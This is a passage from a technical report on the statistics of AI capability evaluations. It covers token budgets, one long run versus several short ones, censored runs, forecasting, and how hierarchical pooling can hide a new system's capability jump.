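| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
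| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The raw gains are hard to compare because the TerminalBench cap rose by less than half a doubling and the HealthBench cap by more than nine doublings. Per doubling, TerminalBench responded almost as strongly as FrontierMath. HealthBench is flat over a huge range, but the SWE-Bench Pro figure covers only the range above 16 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because the test used only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is 1.4 problems, and the gain varied widely between systems.

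These runs had a token cap, but the scaffold also ended a run when an AI judge found three or more equivalent submissions in a row, to prevent pointless loops. Without feedback, this rule ended 66% of runs on TerminalBench and 92% to 100% on the other four benchmarks. A higher token cap could not have helped those runs, though a scaffold that pushed the system towards a new approach might have. Feedback had this effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points over the first submission alone with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points without it.

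It is also hard to tell whether a curve has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the cap, or 0.3 points over the last doubling. By this rule, all six systems were still improving on TerminalBench, and so were all ten that AISI had tested on the hacking challenges. But each FrontierMath curve comes from 60 runs, so a single late success adds 1.7 points and turns a flat curve into a rising one. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, two late successes in 500 runs have the same effect.

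All these curves come from finished runs. A run that first succeeded after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at every cap below 3 million and as a success at every cap above. One set of runs therefore gives the whole curve, but its points are not independent, since one lucky run raises the success rate at all higher caps. The logistic fit to four token caps earlier in the report assumed separate runs at each cap, so its standard errors don't apply here. A system that knows it has a small budget may also work differently from one whose run is cut off afterward in the analysis. *OpenRUA* (2026), which tests AI systems on robot control, draws the same distinction between its curves and runs made under each cap.

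Readers often can't tell which budget a published score refers to. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on their five main benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

### One long run or several short ones

Ten million tokens can pay for one long run (serial effort) or ten runs of one million (parallel effort). Let F(t) be the probability that a run succeeds within t tokens. Splitting a budget B into k equal runs gives a success probability of

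1 − [1 − F(B/k)]ᵏ

If every token brings success with the same small probability, then F(t) = 1 − exp(−λt), and the chance of at least one success is 1 − exp(−λB) for any k, so splitting the budget makes no difference. One long run does better if the task needs a lot of work before success is possible, while restarts do better if runs can go irretrievably wrong.

Many tasks have both features. Suppose 40% of a system's runs on some task commit to a hopeless approach and never succeed. In the other 60%, the tokens needed for success have a median of 4 million and a standard deviation of one doubling (normally distributed on the log scale). The probability of success is then:

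| Total tokens | One run | Ten equal runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 54% | 13% |
| 20 million | 59% | 63% |
| 40 million | 60% | 97% |

Below about 19 million tokens, the short runs end before they can make much progress. Above that, ten fresh starts help more than the extra length.

McFadyen and colleagues found the same kind of crossover when they reanalysed their runs at equal total tokens. The success rates below are averages over the six systems at the tested cap:

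| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Total tokens at which ten became better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

The two benchmarks where restarts helped early consist of questions that a system answers without tools. The other three require a long series of actions in a working environment, which a short run may not complete. Part of the HealthBench gain comes from counting an answer as a success if it scores above the median, because ordinary variation in quality then makes the best of ten answers likely to pass.

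Newer systems gained less from restarts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one, even at the full cap. These comparisons are noisy because each task had only ten runs in total. They presumably pool the two feedback conditions, so each task gives only one yes-or-no result for success in ten runs.

*EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's research group Seed, compares one long run with repeated short attempts on day-long tasks with partial credit. On 17 tasks, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 when it worked for 12 hours without a break, and 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and only the best counted. In the long run, the system kept its files and feedback, so later work could build on earlier work.

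An attacker may care more about the cost of a success than about the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a measure proposed by Irregular, an AI security company, which divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. In the example above, this is about 20 million tokens per success at a cap of 2 million, 11 million at a cap of 6 million, and 38 million at a cap of 50 million. A low cap cuts off runs that were about to succeed, while a high cap lets hopeless runs keep using tokens. On their hard tasks, AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success fell and then rose as the cap increased. The cap with the lowest cost per success is well below the one needed to measure the system's best performance.

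### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues separate three of the reasons a newer system's curve can be higher. Reach is the share of tasks that a system solves in at least two runs. Reliability is its success rate on those tasks. Efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve them. Newer systems had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis (the five above and the hacking challenges) and greater reliability on all except HealthBench. They used significantly fewer tokens on four of the six.

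With five runs per task, reach and reliability are hard to separate. Suppose an older system succeeds in 20% of runs on every task in a suite, and a newer one in 50%. Both can do every task, and only their reliability differs. But the older system succeeds at least twice in five runs on 26% of tasks, compared with 81% for the newer one, so reach appears to triple. Measured reliability rises only from 45% to 58%, because it covers only tasks with at least two successes and so leaves out those where the older system was unlucky. Some of the reported gain in reach may therefore be a gain in reliability. A hierarchical model of each task's success probability would avoid the cut-off at two successes.

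AISI found that newer systems did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Cyber horizons under different caps

If success depends on the token cap, so does the time horizon. AISI recalculated its 80% time horizons on cyber tasks at several caps, counting a run as a success only if it solved the task within the cap. For the strongest systems, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one recent system, it went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

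For systems released over the past year, horizons also grew about 60% faster at the higher token cap, which would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months. A token cap distorts the growth rate because it lowers the newest systems' measured horizons most, whereas a constant error in human times leaves the growth rate unchanged.

AISI attributes this to longer tasks needing more tokens. For each of 211 METR tasks and 78 hacking challenges, AISI found the successful run that used the fewest tokens, across all systems, and compared its token count with the time the task takes a human. Token use grew as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task 60 times longer needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No system that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, with a cap below 30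 million tokens.

The cap can't fully explain failures on long tasks, though. If it did, a cap 20 times higher would extend the horizon at least 20-fold, but the horizon grew about sevenfold. The exponent may be too low, because the data leave out tasks that no system solved within its cap, and those tasks probably need the most tokens.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against treating all growth in token use as extra effort. Systems use more tokens partly because they now complete larger tasks, just as a person takes longer to write a book than a letter without necessarily working harder on each page. To measure the effect of effort, an evaluator has to vary the token cap on the same tasks.

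### Tokens to success as survival data

A run that hits its token cap without succeeding shows only that success would have needed more tokens, if it was possible at all. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends before some patients have recovered. They call such observations censored and handle them with survival analysis.

Pooling runs with different token caps can underestimate the success rate at the higher cap. Suppose an evaluator caps ten runs at 2.5 million tokens and ten at 5 million. Four runs in each group succeed within 2.5 million tokens, and three of the six remaining runs in the second group succeed by 5 million. Pooling gives 11 successes in 20 runs, or 55%, but this treats the six unsuccessful runs stopped at 2.5 million as if they had failed at 5 million. The Kaplan–Meier method counts each run only for as long as it was observed. It estimates that 40%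 of runs succeed by 2.5 million tokens and that half of the rest succeed by 5 million, for a total of 40% + 60% × 50% = 70%.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which testers used runs capped at 2.5 million and 5 million tokens to simulate a range of token limits. A run counted as a success only if it succeeded within the simulated limit. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, one system gained almost nothing from a larger budget. If the testers simply pooled the two groups of runs, they would understate success above 2.5 million tokens.

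To estimate success beyond the cap, the analyst needs a model. A simple one is the model behind the serial and parallel example. A share π of runs would eventually succeed, and in those runs log₂ of the tokens needed is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of success within t tokens is

F(t) = π Φ((log₂ t − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A run that succeeds at t tokens contributes the slope of F at that point (with respect to log₂ t) to the likelihood, and a run censored at c contributes 1 − F(c). Statisticians call this a cure model, because in medicine π is often the share of patients who don't relapse, or its complement.

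When the cap is low, two different systems can produce the same data. Suppose 2 of 20 runs succeed before a cap of 1 million tokens, one at 600,000 and the other at 900,000, and σ is known to be one doubling. The system might be slow but certain to succeed eventually, with π = 100% and a median of 2.4 million tokens. Or it might be quick but usually stuck, with π = 14% and a median of about 700,000 tokens in the runs that succeed. The data are only 2.4 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. Yet at 10 million tokens, the first system would succeed 98% of the time and the second only 14%. A few much longer runs would distinguish the two.

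Analysts should also distinguish runs that get permanently stuck on a task the system can do from runs that fail because the system can't do the task at all, since restarting helps only in the first case. One run per task isn't enough to tell the two apart. A run that the scaffold stopped for repeating itself also shouldn't be treated as an ordinary censored run. That would assume it would have done as well as the runs that continued, even though it was stopped because it was stuck.

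### Steep curves for single tasks

On AISI's hacking challenges, each doubling of the token cap adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the overall success rate. Success rates on individual tasks can follow very different curves. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) found, in two sets of agent tasks, that the number of tokens needed to succeed at any one task varies little between runs on a log scale. Each task's success rate therefore follows a steep, S-shaped curve as the cap increases. If some tasks become solvable at 1 million tokens, others at 3 million and others at 10 million, their average success rate rises gradually.

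The narrow spread also shows that a long run differs from a series of short attempts. If a system succeeded by making independent guesses, the number of tokens to success would follow an exponential distribution, and the slowest tenth of successes would take at least 22 times as long as the fastest tenth. If the task instead had ten steps in a row, each with its own exponential waiting time, slow steps would partly offset fast ones and the factor would fall to 2.3. Jorgensen and colleagues model progress as a random walk, which can also produce a narrow spread if progress is mostly forward. When a task has a narrow spread, splitting the budget into runs that are each too short will almost always fail.

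Jorgensen and colleagues also report that Bayesian fits to 20 runs, censored at 1 million tokens, could distinguish successive generations of systems. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to about 27 billion tokens in total. The abstract is unclear about whether the 20 runs were per task or in total. Twenty runs per task would use up to 2.1 billion tokens, about 8% of the full budget, while 20 runs in total would use at most 20 million, less than 0.1%.

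Distinguishing two systems is easier than estimating what one of them can do at 50 million tokens. Early successes may show that the newer system is faster, but not how many more tasks it would eventually solve. Jorgensen and colleagues found that it is hard to predict which tasks a new system unlocks, and conclude that evaluators will need to keep lengthening runs.

### Forecasting long runs from short ones

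Forecasts of average scores have been accurate over short distances. For *EdgeBench*, Seed fitted an S-shaped curve in log time to each system's average score over 134 tasks. For all five systems, curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores up to hour 12 with a typical error of less than 1 point out of 100. But going from 6.5 to 12 hours is less than one doubling, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out most of the long plateaus and sudden jumps that single tasks often showed.

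Liu and colleagues tried to forecast scores on single tasks, which is harder. They took the published *EdgeBench* scores for 252 system-task pairs and predicted each 12-hour score from the scores at 2 and 4 hours. They compared Seed's S-shaped curve with one that assumes the same chance of success in every hour, multiplied by a ceiling. They pulled the estimates for both curves towards typical values from other tasks in the same category, because two scores are too few to fit either curve reliably.

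| Forecast for | Median error, constant-chance curve | Median error, S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 8 hours | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| 10 hours | 8.9% | 8.8% |
| 12 hours | 10.7% | 10.9% |

These errors are relative to the actual score. At 12 hours, about half the forecasts were within 10%, and roughly a third were off by 20% or more. The choice of curve made little difference to the errors.

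The forecasts may not be much better than assuming no further progress. In Seed's averages, Opus 4.8 scored 45.7 at 4 hours and 51.3 at 12 hours, a gap of 11% of the final score. For the other four systems, the gap was 13% to 19%. These figures come from averages over tasks, and the median gap for single tasks could differ. Liu and colleagues don't report how accurate the assumption of no further progress would be.

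The *EdgeBench* tasks also give partial credit, so early scores contain some information about later ones. A pass-or-fail task may show only failures until the system solves it. Going from 4 to 12 hours is 1.6 doublings, while going from 1 million to 50 million tokens is 5.6. AISI lists estimating high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question and is developing methods for it. For now, a forecast from low-budget runs seems useful for planning an evaluation, but it is weak evidence that a system falls below a decision line.

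### Effort other than tokens

Evaluators can also improve a system's results with better prompts, tools, scaffolds or settings. These changes have no natural scale, but evaluators can express their effect as the increase in tokens or time that would have the same benefit. On 42 *EdgeBench* tasks, a version of Opus 4.8 with a context window of 1 million tokens scored 5.8 points higher after 2 hours than a version with 200,000, and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours. On the full set of tasks, doubling the time from 2 to 4 hours added 6.7 points, and from 6 to 12 hours added 3.2. If the 42 tasks are similar to the rest, the longer context helped a little less than doubling the time early on, and more than doubling it later.

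Comparing even two settings takes many runs. In *OpenRUA*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of 200 runs at medium reasoning effort and 69.0% of 200 runs at high effort. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference is −3 to 16 percentage points, which includes zero. Using the same tasks and starting conditions for both settings, and analysing the results in pairs, would usually narrow the interval.

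AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025, in its *Science of Evaluations* series) sets out a procedure for such comparisons. It covers techniques from carefully written prompts to external tools, and is meant to keep evaluators from underestimating what a system can do.

Trying many techniques can also cause an overestimate. Suppose an evaluator tests eight prompts with ten runs each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. On average, the best of the eight will score 72% by luck. Scoring the chosen prompt only on fresh runs removes this bias, as does scoring it on separate tasks, which is AISI's approach. The report should include the number of prompts tried alongside the token cap, because a well-resourced attacker could try many more.

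## Where exchangeability fails, and what to do about it

Every pooled estimate so far has relied on exchangeability. If that assumption is wrong, pooling still narrows the intervals, but it pulls the estimates towards the wrong values. The estimate for a new and unusually capable system is most at risk.

### What the assumption says

The results X₁, …, Xₙ on n tasks are exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same under any reordering of the task labels. For example, succeeding on tasks 1 and 2 and failing task 3 must be as likely as succeeding on tasks 2 and 3 and failing task 1. The tasks can differ in difficulty, as long as the analyst has no reason beforehand to think any particular task is harder. The results can also be correlated, so that success on one task is a reason to expect success on the others.

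Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that if such a sequence could continue forever, the results behave as if someone had first drawn a distribution at random and then drawn each result independently from it (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026, *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*). A hierarchical model has this structure, so an analyst who accepts exchangeability has accepted some model of that kind. Choosing a normal or beta distribution requires a further assumption beyond the theorem.

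It also follows that two results can't be negatively correlated. A hand-picked suite can violate this. For example, if a designer includes exactly five tasks that suit a system and five that don't, each task has a five in ten chance of suiting it, but once one task is known to suit it, the chance for each of the others drops to four in nine.

Analysts usually know something that distinguishes the members of a group, such as a system's release date or a task's domain. They can include these differences in the model and make the weaker assumption that the members are exchangeable after accounting for them. Lin and colleagues, for example, treat questions from the MMLU benchmark as exchangeable within a hierarchy of subjects and domains.

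Evaluators can also make tasks exchangeable by drawing them at random from a fixed suite. Lin and colleagues show that the gap between the sample's score and the full suite's score then has a bound that doesn't depend on how the tasks vary. For 20 tasks drawn from 80, the two scores are within 26 percentage points of each other at least 95% of the time. This bound is loose and doesn't cover tasks outside the suite.

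### Systems that follow a trend and share a lineage

According to METR, the longest time horizons of AI systems doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Anyone who knows the release dates therefore expects the newest system to have a longer time horizon than its predecessors. This means the systems aren't exchangeable, although their deviations from the trend might be.

Systems from the same developer also resemble each other. *OpenGameEval* (2026) tested 13 systems from four developers on 84 tasks in a game engine, with 16 attempts per task. Differences between developers accounted for 76% of the variance in ability, even when the statistical model ignored which developer made each system. If each developer had the same number of systems, 13 systems this similar would provide about as much information about average ability as five unrelated ones. An analyst who treats them as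 13 independent systems will be overconfident about both the average and the spread.

Sometimes the old and new systems have no tasks in common because the evaluator has replaced an easy suite with a harder one. A hierarchical model will still produce a comparison, but the estimated gap between the systems comes from assumptions about how much harder the new suite is. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that priors can't supply the missing evidence when nothing connects two groups of results.

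### Tasks that come in families, or that someone selected or leaked

Results within a task family are correlated, so swapping a task with one from another family changes the joint probability. The family effect described earlier accounts for this correlation. Selection and leakage are harder to account for because they affect systems differently.

Designers often keep only the tasks that an existing system fails. Suppose a system has a 50% success rate on every candidate task, and the designer keeps the tasks it failed in all three trial runs. Its recorded score on the final suite is 0%. A new system of the same ability will score about 50%, which looks like a large improvement. Running the old system again on the selected tasks corrects the comparison, because it will also score about 50%.

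Task selection can also favour AI systems. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR expects nearly all benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same domain, because benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score and therefore easy to train on. Pooling more benchmark tasks can't correct this bias, because they all share it.

Leaked tasks distort comparisons between systems when only one of them saw the answers in training. Suppose a system would succeed 20% of the time on each of ten tasks, but three have leaked and it always solves those. Its average is 44%, and a hierarchical model will predict 44% for a new task. An equally able system trained before the leak would average 20%. The leaked tasks also inflate the between-task variance, so the hierarchical model pools the seven clean tasks less than it should. Fitting the private tasks separately, as METR did for Opus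 4.6, is a good check if there are enough of them.

### When a newer system does worse on some tasks

Most hierarchical models can't represent reversals like those AISI found on 10% to 30% of tasks, because they give each system one ability score and assume that higher ability raises the probability of success on every task. *OpenGameEval* acknowledges that, in its own model, no task can be easier for a weaker system.

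However, chance alone produces many reversals when there are few runs. If an older system succeeded in 50% of runs on every task and a newer one in 60%, the newer system would still score worse on about 26% of tasks with five runs each. On real tasks, systems tend to succeed in nearly all runs or almost none, so chance produces fewer reversals, but an analyst should still estimate how many to expect before treating the observed ones as real.

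Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, removed this source of noise by having each system give one deterministic answer per question. They compared five pairs of successive small open-weight systems. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the older versions solved 43 to 125, and the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of the problems their predecessors had solved.

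Such a figure depends on its denominator. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of problems that the older system solved, while *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an earlier paper on the same subject, divides by all problems. If the older system solved 50 problems in a suite of 100 and the newer one fails 10 of those 50, the rate is 20% by the first definition and 10% by the second. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of these failures when the newer system's average gain was smaller.

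Reversals can also cluster in particular skills. *AutoLab* (2026) compared four pairs of successive systems on 36 research and engineering tasks. Three of the newer systems improved modestly overall. The fourth, Qwen 3.6 Plus, still scored well on model development (0.88) but scored at or near zero on system optimization, puzzles and GPU programming. The beta-binomial term in Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model allows for unexpected results, but it draws them separately for each system-task pair, so it can't represent the loss of a whole skill.

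A sudden gain in one skill is the greater worry for a safety evaluation. If a system improves by 2 logits in one of five equally weighted skills and not at all in the others, its average ability rises by only 0.4 logits. Evaluators could easily mistake that rise for noise, even if the improved skill is finding security flaws.

There is also evidence that generations differ more on hard tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that gains in reach were significantly larger on harder tasks in three of six benchmarks. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, because a system that already solves the easy tasks can't improve much on them. McFadyen and colleagues also measured gains in percentage points, so even a uniform shift on the logit scale would produce some of this pattern.

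### Human time outside software

A time horizon treats tasks that take humans the same time as exchangeable, which is useful only if human time predicts difficulty for AI. METR examined this by fitting logistic curves to existing benchmarks in several domains. For questions about videos, it found that the relationship between video length and difficulty was too weak to calculate a horizon. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes.

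Video length is a poor measure of human time, since a person can skip to the relevant part. But METR also tested GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions marked with the length of the relevant segments. Success fell by only 0.9 percentage points per doubling of that length, and the 95% interval included zero. Similarly, the price of a freelance programming job in the SWE-Lancer benchmark didn't significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded.

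In other domains, human time may predict difficulty but on a different scale. METR estimated that horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. One of the two benchmarks behind this estimate, OSWorld, had only overall scores, so METR assumed the slope from its software tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a later version, sorted its tasks by estimated human time. For AI systems, 76% of the tasks over two hours were hard, but so were 44% of those under 30 minutes. A statistical model that took its difficulties from software tasks would greatly overestimate success on the short ones.

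Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied text-based tasks from across the US labour market. Experienced workers rated AI responses to about 12,000 examples, and a response counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. A tenfold increase in the time a person needs for a task lowered the logit of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when they fitted METR's data. They calculate that errors in the recorded times could explain the gap only if the times were typically off by a factor of 5.5.

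With a curve this flat, a threshold in hours means little. The fitted curve crosses 80% success at around three seconds of human work and 50% at around 100 hours. An error of 0.3 logits in a system's estimated ability would change its threshold by a factor of 13. Growth rates are misleading too. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%, while the task length at any fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates, which seems right for any domain with a shallow slope.

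They also say that the slopes differ sharply between job families, with 11 of 22 significantly negative and the rest not. The difference is less clear than that count suggests. The slope for legal work is 0.07 with a standard error of 0.20, so the true slope could be as steep as the overall one. If all 22 true slopes were equal, a standard test on the published slopes and standard errors would show at least this much variation about 12% of the time. Partial pooling would pull most of the noisy slopes close to an average of about −0.19, which would probably be an improvement here.

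### How pooling can hide a jump

Suppose the 50% horizons of older systems centre on 2 hours with a spread of one doubling, and a new system's own runs give an estimate of 16 hours with a standard error of 1.5 doublings. That much noise is realistic for a small evaluation, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings even with the full suite.

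The shrinkage formula from earlier gives the system's own data a weight of 1² / (1² + 1.5²), or 0.31. The system's own estimate is three doublings above the older systems' centre, so the pooled estimate is only 0.92 doublings above it, at about 3.8 hours. If the analyst instead centres the distribution on a trend that predicts 8 hours for this release date, with the same spread, the pooled estimate is about 9.9 hours.

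| Analysis | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Probability that it exceeds 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system's runs alone | 16 hours | 2.1 to 123 hours | 75% |
| Pooled with older systems | 3.8 hours | 1.2 to 12 hours | 10% |
| Pooled around the trend | 9.9 hours | 3.2 to 31 hours | 64% |

The analysis pooled with older systems gives the lowest upper limit and, for a decision line at 8 hours, the most reassuring result. Its interval excludes the 16 hours estimated from the new system's own runs. The pooled estimate would cross 8 hours only if the new system's own estimate reached 181 hours. If the true horizon were 16 hours, that would happen in only 1% of evaluations.

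The model assumes that the new system came from the same distribution as its predecessors, so it treats most of the apparent jump as noise. It shrinks the estimate more when the data are less precise. With a smaller standard error of 0.5 doublings, the same 16-hour estimate would shrink only to 11 hours. A developer could therefore get a lower, more reassuring estimate by doing fewer runs.

One reason to pool is that unpooled estimates produce false alarms. If the new system's true horizon were 2 hours, its unpooled estimate would exceed 8 hours in 9% of evaluations. Pooling also gives a smaller average squared error on the log scale for any true horizon between about half an hour and 8.3 hours.

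An earlier draft of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) contained such an error. It reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.63 points worse than Opus 4.6 at holding back from giving advice, but the two models had only four scenarios in common. With properly matched data, Opus 4.7 was better.

A false alarm usually leads to more testing, which can correct it, but a missed jump may lead to a release without the necessary safeguards. This difference supports the earlier advice to give a new system's ability a wide prior, even where pooling task difficulties and slopes works well.

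### Checking whether pooling is justified

The most direct check is to leave out part of the data, fit the model to the rest and predict what was left out. The choice of what to leave out has to match the claim being tested. Leaving out individual results, as in the leave-one-out comparison by Hong and colleagues, tests predictions for the same people and tasks. Testing a claim about a new task family requires leaving out whole families, as Nguyen and Fithian did.

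To test a claim about the next system, the analyst should predict each past system using only earlier ones. Otherwise the model can interpolate between a system's predecessor and its successor, which is much easier than predicting a jump. With eight past systems, a correct model's 95% intervals will miss at least once about a third of the time, so one miss is weak evidence against the model. Errors in a consistent direction are more informative, because six successive systems would all beat their median predictions by chance only 1.6% of the time.

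Another check is to simulate results from the fitted model and compare them with the observed results. The simulation should reproduce the number of tasks on which the newer system did worse, and the share of tasks with only successes or only failures. In METR's data that share was 83%, far higher than the shared-slope model predicted assuming independent runs. In *OpenGameEval* it was 55%, even with 16 attempts per task. Matching the average success rate is very little evidence that the model fits well, because the model was fitted to that rate.

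A third check is whether the new data conflict with the prior. In the 16-hour example, the pooled model predicts that a new system's own estimate will centre on 2 hours with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.8 doublings. The observed estimate is 1.66 standard deviations above the centre, and a result at least that high has a probability of 4.8%, so an analyst using a 5% cut-off would just detect the conflict. But the new estimate is so noisy that, if the true horizon were 16 hours, the check would detect the conflict only about half the time, so finding no conflict in a small evaluation is weak evidence that pooling is safe.

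### What each repair costs

**Covariates.** The simplest fix is to include the known differences in the model, such as release date, developer, domain and task family, but each one adds an effect to estimate. For example, if the older systems came out an average of 14 months before the new one, a seven-month doubling time predicts 8 hours for the new system, while the four-month doubling time that METR considered possible for 2024 predicts about 23. Using four months instead of seven would raise the pooled estimate from 9.9 hours to about 20.

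A trend that fits older systems well can also hide a jump by a new one. Suppose the trend explains most of the variation among older systems, leaving a spread of half a doubling around it. The weight on the new system's runs then falls to 0.1, so the pooled estimate of 8.6 hours is mostly the trend's forecast.

Difficulty estimated from AI systems' past results can be a better task covariate than human time. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates difficulty this way and calibrates it to human time, which avoids timing people on every new task. However, the estimates come from older systems and may not suit a system with different strengths.

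An analyst can pool results separately within each domain or developer's family, and can give each system a separate ability for each skill. This prevents a weak group from lowering the estimates for a strong one. But each group may have only three or four members, so the amount of pooling depends largely on the prior on the spread. Groups also need some tasks in common if they are to be compared. Those runs are worth paying for because task-related errors partly cancel when two systems attempt the same tasks, which is why METR's error bars are somewhat smaller for comparisons between systems than for individual horizons.

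Evaluators can sometimes borrow information from other tasks about how the measurements behave without assuming that abilities are similar across tasks. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) considers evaluations where an AI grader scores every answer and people check only a few. Its method uses the other tasks to learn how the grader's scores relate to human judgements. It applies that relationship to all the answers in the target task, then corrects the average using the target task's own human labels. If the tasks differ, the result is less precise, but in large samples it isn't biased towards the other tasks. The method needs a cheap score for every answer, and its stated coverage is only approximate when there are very few human labels.

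Under a normal distribution, members far from the centre are extremely rare. A Student t distribution with a few degrees of freedom has heavier tails, so it pulls the estimates for ordinary members toward the centre about as much as a normal distribution does, but pulls those for clear outliers much less.

A mixture lets a member opt out of pooling altogether. Statisticians developed the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, for basket trials, which test one drug on several types of cancer at once. One type may respond very differently from the rest. Applied to AI systems, with θ as a system's log horizon, the model is:

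θ ~ N(μ, τ²) with probability π, and θ ~ N(m, v²) with probability 1 − π

The first distribution is shared, and the second is a wide prior for a member that differs from the others. The data update π for each member, so if the new system's estimate is far from the rest, the model gives more weight to the second distribution and pools less.

The table applies these models to the 16-hour example. The t distribution has three degrees of freedom and a scale of one doubling. The mixture's wide prior is centred on 2 hours with a standard deviation of three doublings. The middle columns give the probability, over repeated evaluations, that the estimate exceeds 8 hours.

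| Model for the new system | Estimate | Exceeds 8 hours if the truth is 16 | Exceeds 8 hours if the truth is 2 | Estimate with a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.8 hours | 1% | under 0.1% | 11 hours |
| Student t | 4.9 hours | 25% | 0.4% | 13 hours |
| Mixture, 20% chance of opting out | 5.0 hours | 27% | 0.5% | 13 hours |
| Mixture, 50% chance of opting out | 6.9 hours | 44% | 1.5% | 15 hours |
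| No pooling | 16 hours | 75% | 9% | 16 hours |

The robust models work well with good data, but with few runs they still miss most jumps because the new system's estimate is too noisy to show that it is an outlier. In the mixture model, the data raise a 50% prior chance of opting out only to 59%, and a 20% prior chance only to 26%. The result therefore depends largely on the prior chance the analyst chooses, so the analyst should report that choice and the estimate under at least one other.

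The best choice depends on how harmful each error is. Suppose the new system has a 10% chance of a 16-hour horizon and a 90% chance of a 2-hour one, and the evaluator acts whenever the estimate exceeds 8 hours. No pooling then has lower expected harm than the 50% mixture if a missed jump is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet when a missed jump could cause severe harm, so evaluators should report the unpooled estimate next to any pooled one.

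## Dividing a budget between tasks and repeated runs

The pooling models' estimates for the 16-hour system differed so much mainly because the system's own results were noisy. An evaluator can reduce that noise by adding tasks or by repeating existing ones, but under a fixed budget, adding tasks means fewer repeated runs.

### The variance of a mean score

Suppose a system attempts m tasks, r times each, and the evaluator reports the average success rate. Let pⱼ be the system's true success probability on task j. The between-task variance, σ_b², is the variance of pⱼ over the population of tasks (here in probabilities, not logits). A single run on task j has variance pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), and the run variance, σ_w², is the average of this variance over tasks.

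Averaging r runs on a task divides the run variance by r, so each task's observed rate has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/r. Averaging over m independently drawn tasks divides this by m:

Var = σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mr)

Extra repeats shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both.

If the between-task variance σ_b² is 0.15 and the within-task variance σ_w² is 0.10, the average success rate p̄ is 50%, because the two variances always add up to p̄(1 − p̄) for pass-or-fail results. Running 100 tasks once each gives a variance of 0.25/100 and a standard error of 5 percentage points. Running 20 tasks five times each also takes 100 runs, but the variance is 0.15/20 + 0.10/100 = 0.0085, and the standard error is about 9 points. Even with unlimited repeats, it would take 60 tasks to match the standard error of the 100 single runs.

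If the tasks are all near the 50% point and the slope is 0.58 logits per doubling, as in METR's shared-slope fit, an error of 5 percentage points changes the estimated time horizon by a factor of about 1.3, and an error of 9 points changes it by a factor of about 1.6.

### When a new task costs more than a run

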